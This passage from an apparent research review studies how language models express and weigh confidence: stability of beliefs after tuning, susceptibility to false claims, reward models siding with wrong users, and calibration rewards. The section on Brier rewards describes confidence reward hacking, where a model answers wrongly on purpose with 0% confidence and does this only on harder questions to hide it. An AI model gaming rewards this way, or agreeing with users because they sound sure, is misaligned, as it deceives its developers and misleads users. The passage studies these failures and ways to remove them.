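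For GPT-5, such predictions were off by 0.11 on average within the same task and 0.26 across tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its markers covered only a narrow range of confidence. Most models ranked their markers in a similar order from task to task, but for several of them this depended largely on the contrast with sentences that had no marker. Without those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A person or model reading an assistant's "perhaps" therefore can't assume it means the same thing in mathematics as in medicine.

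### Whether tuned models believe others less

Training that makes assistants sound surer could also make them hold their answers more firmly, and so make them harder to persuade. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) takes beliefs shared by the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, such as where cities are and what words mean, and compares how stable they are in each version. They were more stable in the tuned version in 77.8% of comparisons, but the size of the difference varied a lot.

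*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* reports results from EoBench, a benchmark that words one false claim in 19 ways. Base models usually followed false claims at least as often as their tuned versions did. Qwen3-8B was the clear exception. Its tuned version followed false claims 10.6% more than the base version in the conference paper and 18.1% more in the revised one.

The filter for prior knowledge doesn't easily explain this reversal. The base version of Qwen3-8B was among the models that passed the filter on the most facts, so its test set probably included more obscure facts, on which models are easier to sway. That should have made the base version look more persuadable than the tuned one.

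The researchers suggest that tuned models follow fewer false claims because instruction tuning rewards attention to instructions and examples in the prompt. This seems to imply the opposite effect, because the false claim is also in the prompt, and a model that pays more attention to the prompt should follow that claim more often. Greater attention to the prompt might help explain Qwen3-8B, but not the other models.

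A lower overall acceptance rate doesn't show that tuning reduced the effect of confidence. In a hypothetical example, a base model accepts 80% of firm claims and 60% of hedged ones. Two different kinds of tuning could each halve the average of those rates but leave different gaps between them.

| Model | Firm claims accepted | Hedged claims accepted | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 80% | 60% | 70% | 20 points |
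| First tuned version | 50% | 20% | 35% | 30 points |
| Second tuned version | 35% | 35% | 35% | None |

Both tuned versions are equally hard to persuade, but wording affects the first more than it affected the base model and has no effect on the second. In the first version, the gap between firm and hedged claims widened in both percentage points and odds. The odds of accepting a firm claim were 2.7 times those for a hedged one in the base model and 4 times in the first tuned version. If acceptance had instead fallen to 40% for firm claims and 20% for hedged ones, the gap would have stayed the same on both measures.

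EoBench could show which of these patterns is closer to the truth, but the published analysis doesn't, because it compares base and tuned models on groups of wording and puts "definitely" and "might be" in the same group, epistemic stance. For Llama 3 3B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, tuning lowered the rate more in this group than in any other. These models became more sensitive to confidence if most of that drop came from hedged claims, as in the first tuned version, and less sensitive if most of it came from firm claims.

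The researchers plot the rate for each wording in every model, but they don't quantify how tuning changed the gap between strong and weak claims or test whether the gap changed. They have released their data and code, so someone could do both without designing a new experiment. The comparison would be best limited to facts that both versions of a model know, because the current filter gives each version its own set.

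In the best existing comparison of wordings, Parikh found that models preferred "maybe?" to "right?" only after alignment training. Such training can therefore change how a model responds to a user's confidence, at least on personal choices with no right answer.

Reward models can also encourage assistants to agree with users, however confident the users are. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions the models could otherwise judge correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single direction from the models' activations couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. An assistant trained on such scores might agree with a confident user mainly because the user made the claim. The experiment didn't vary how sure the user sounded, so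 it can't show whether the bias favors confident users more than hesitant ones.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can try to correct overconfidence by rewarding a model for stating how likely it is to be right. The squared-distance score from the stock forecasts, known as the Brier score, can serve as a reward if we subtract it from 1. If the model states confidence $c$, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

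$$\text{reward}=1-(c-y)^2$$

Suppose a model answers 60% of some kind of question correctly, and its reward is 1 minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. If it always states 100% confidence, its reward is 1 when right and 0 when wrong, for an average of 0.60. If it states 60%, its reward is 0.84 when right and 0.64 when wrong, for an average of 0.76. No other stated confidence gives a higher average, so this reward favors confidence that matches the model's accuracy. A reward for correctness alone is the same whatever confidence the model states, so it gives no incentive to express uncertainty.

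But the model could earn this reward's maximum of 1.00 by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. Adding one point for each right answer removes the incentive to answer wrongly.

| What the model does | Brier reward alone | With a point for right answers |
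|---|---|---|
| Tries to answer and claims 100% | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Tries to answer and claims 60% | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| Answers wrongly on purpose and claims 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The relative weight of the two parts of the reward matters. If the Brier reward counts double, a model with a 40% chance of being right gets an average reward of 1.92 by trying and stating 40%, but 2.00 by failing on purpose and stating 0%. It would still try on easier questions, which would make the cheating harder to notice. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on practical datasets can do this when the reward allows it.

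They also worked out which rewards are safe. Higher stated confidence must raise the reward for right answers and lower it for wrong ones, and the expected reward must be highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. That highest expected reward must also rise with the chance of being right, so that a model never gains by making an answer worse. The Brier reward meets this last condition as long as its weight is no greater than that of the point for a right answer.

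Many rewards satisfy all of these conditions but can push models in different directions. A model in training rarely states exactly the right confidence, so it matters whether the reward penalizes a claim that is 20 points too high more or less than one that is 20 points too low. Tan and colleagues designed rewards of both kinds and found that they tended to make models relatively underconfident or overconfident, as intended. A developer could therefore choose a reward that favors caution for uses such as medical advice, where confident mistakes can do serious harm.

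Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, avoid the loophole in another way. Their model first answers a question and then, in a separate step, states its confidence from 0 to 10. Training adjusts only the second step, so the model can't raise its reward by deliberately answering wrong. The reward is the logarithm of the stated confidence, as a fraction, if the answer is right, and the logarithm of 1 minus that fraction if it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time averages a reward of -0.67 if it claims 60% confidence and -0.98 if it claims 90%. The penalty for a wrong answer given with complete confidence would be infinite, so the researchers cap it.

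Researchers trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions. Before training, it was right 63% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 35 percentage points on average. Training improved its calibration substantially, and the improvement carried over to common-sense and medical questions. In the same comparison, two methods from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, meant to correct the bias toward high confidence, left gaps of about 33 and 36 points between confidence and accuracy.

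### Whether any remedy changes whom a model believes

The calibration rewards depend only on the model's own answer and its stated confidence. A model could learn from them to give 60% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time, and still accept any claim that someone else states with certainty. Tan and colleagues supplied source texts with some questions, so the model had to use what others had written, but they didn't vary how confident those texts sounded. Neither they nor Bani-Harouni and colleagues report how the trained models responded to firm and hedged claims from other people.

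Some training methods include a listener. Ulmer and colleagues describe one, LACIE, in which a speaker model answers questions and a listener model decides whether to accept each answer. The method favors answers that are right and accepted, or wrong and rejected, but it trains only the speaker, which learns what wording the listener will accept. If the listener accepts firm wording too readily, training pushes the speaker harder to hedge its wrong answers, but another speaker can still mislead the listener as easily as before.

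The correction to reward models is a closer test, because a reward model judges text that someone else wrote. After the correction, the same hedge lowered a right answer's score much less, so the correction changed how these models treated hesitant speakers. However, Fein and colleagues tested it on grading, whereas an assistant that reads "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is London" has to decide how likely London is. Ignoring the hedge completely would be a mistake if the speaker hedges mostly when wrong.

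As the debate experiments suggested, a model that states its own confidence accurately may still be poor at using the confidence others express. A simple test would be to give a model firm, plain and hedged claims before and after calibration training, and see whether the differences in how much it trusts them change.

Developers could also use the Brier reward to train a model to judge other speakers' claims. The model would read a claim along with the speaker's record, state how likely the claim is, and earn a reward based on whether the claim was true. If a speaker is right 60% of the time when he says "definitely", a model that gives his firm claims a probability of 100% earns 0.60 on average, and one that gives them 60% earns 0.76. The training would need speakers with different records, or the model could do well by giving every firm claim the same probability. If a second speaker is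 right 95% of the time when she says "definitely", a model that still answered 60% would earn 0.83 on average for her firm claims, and one that used her record would earn 0.95.
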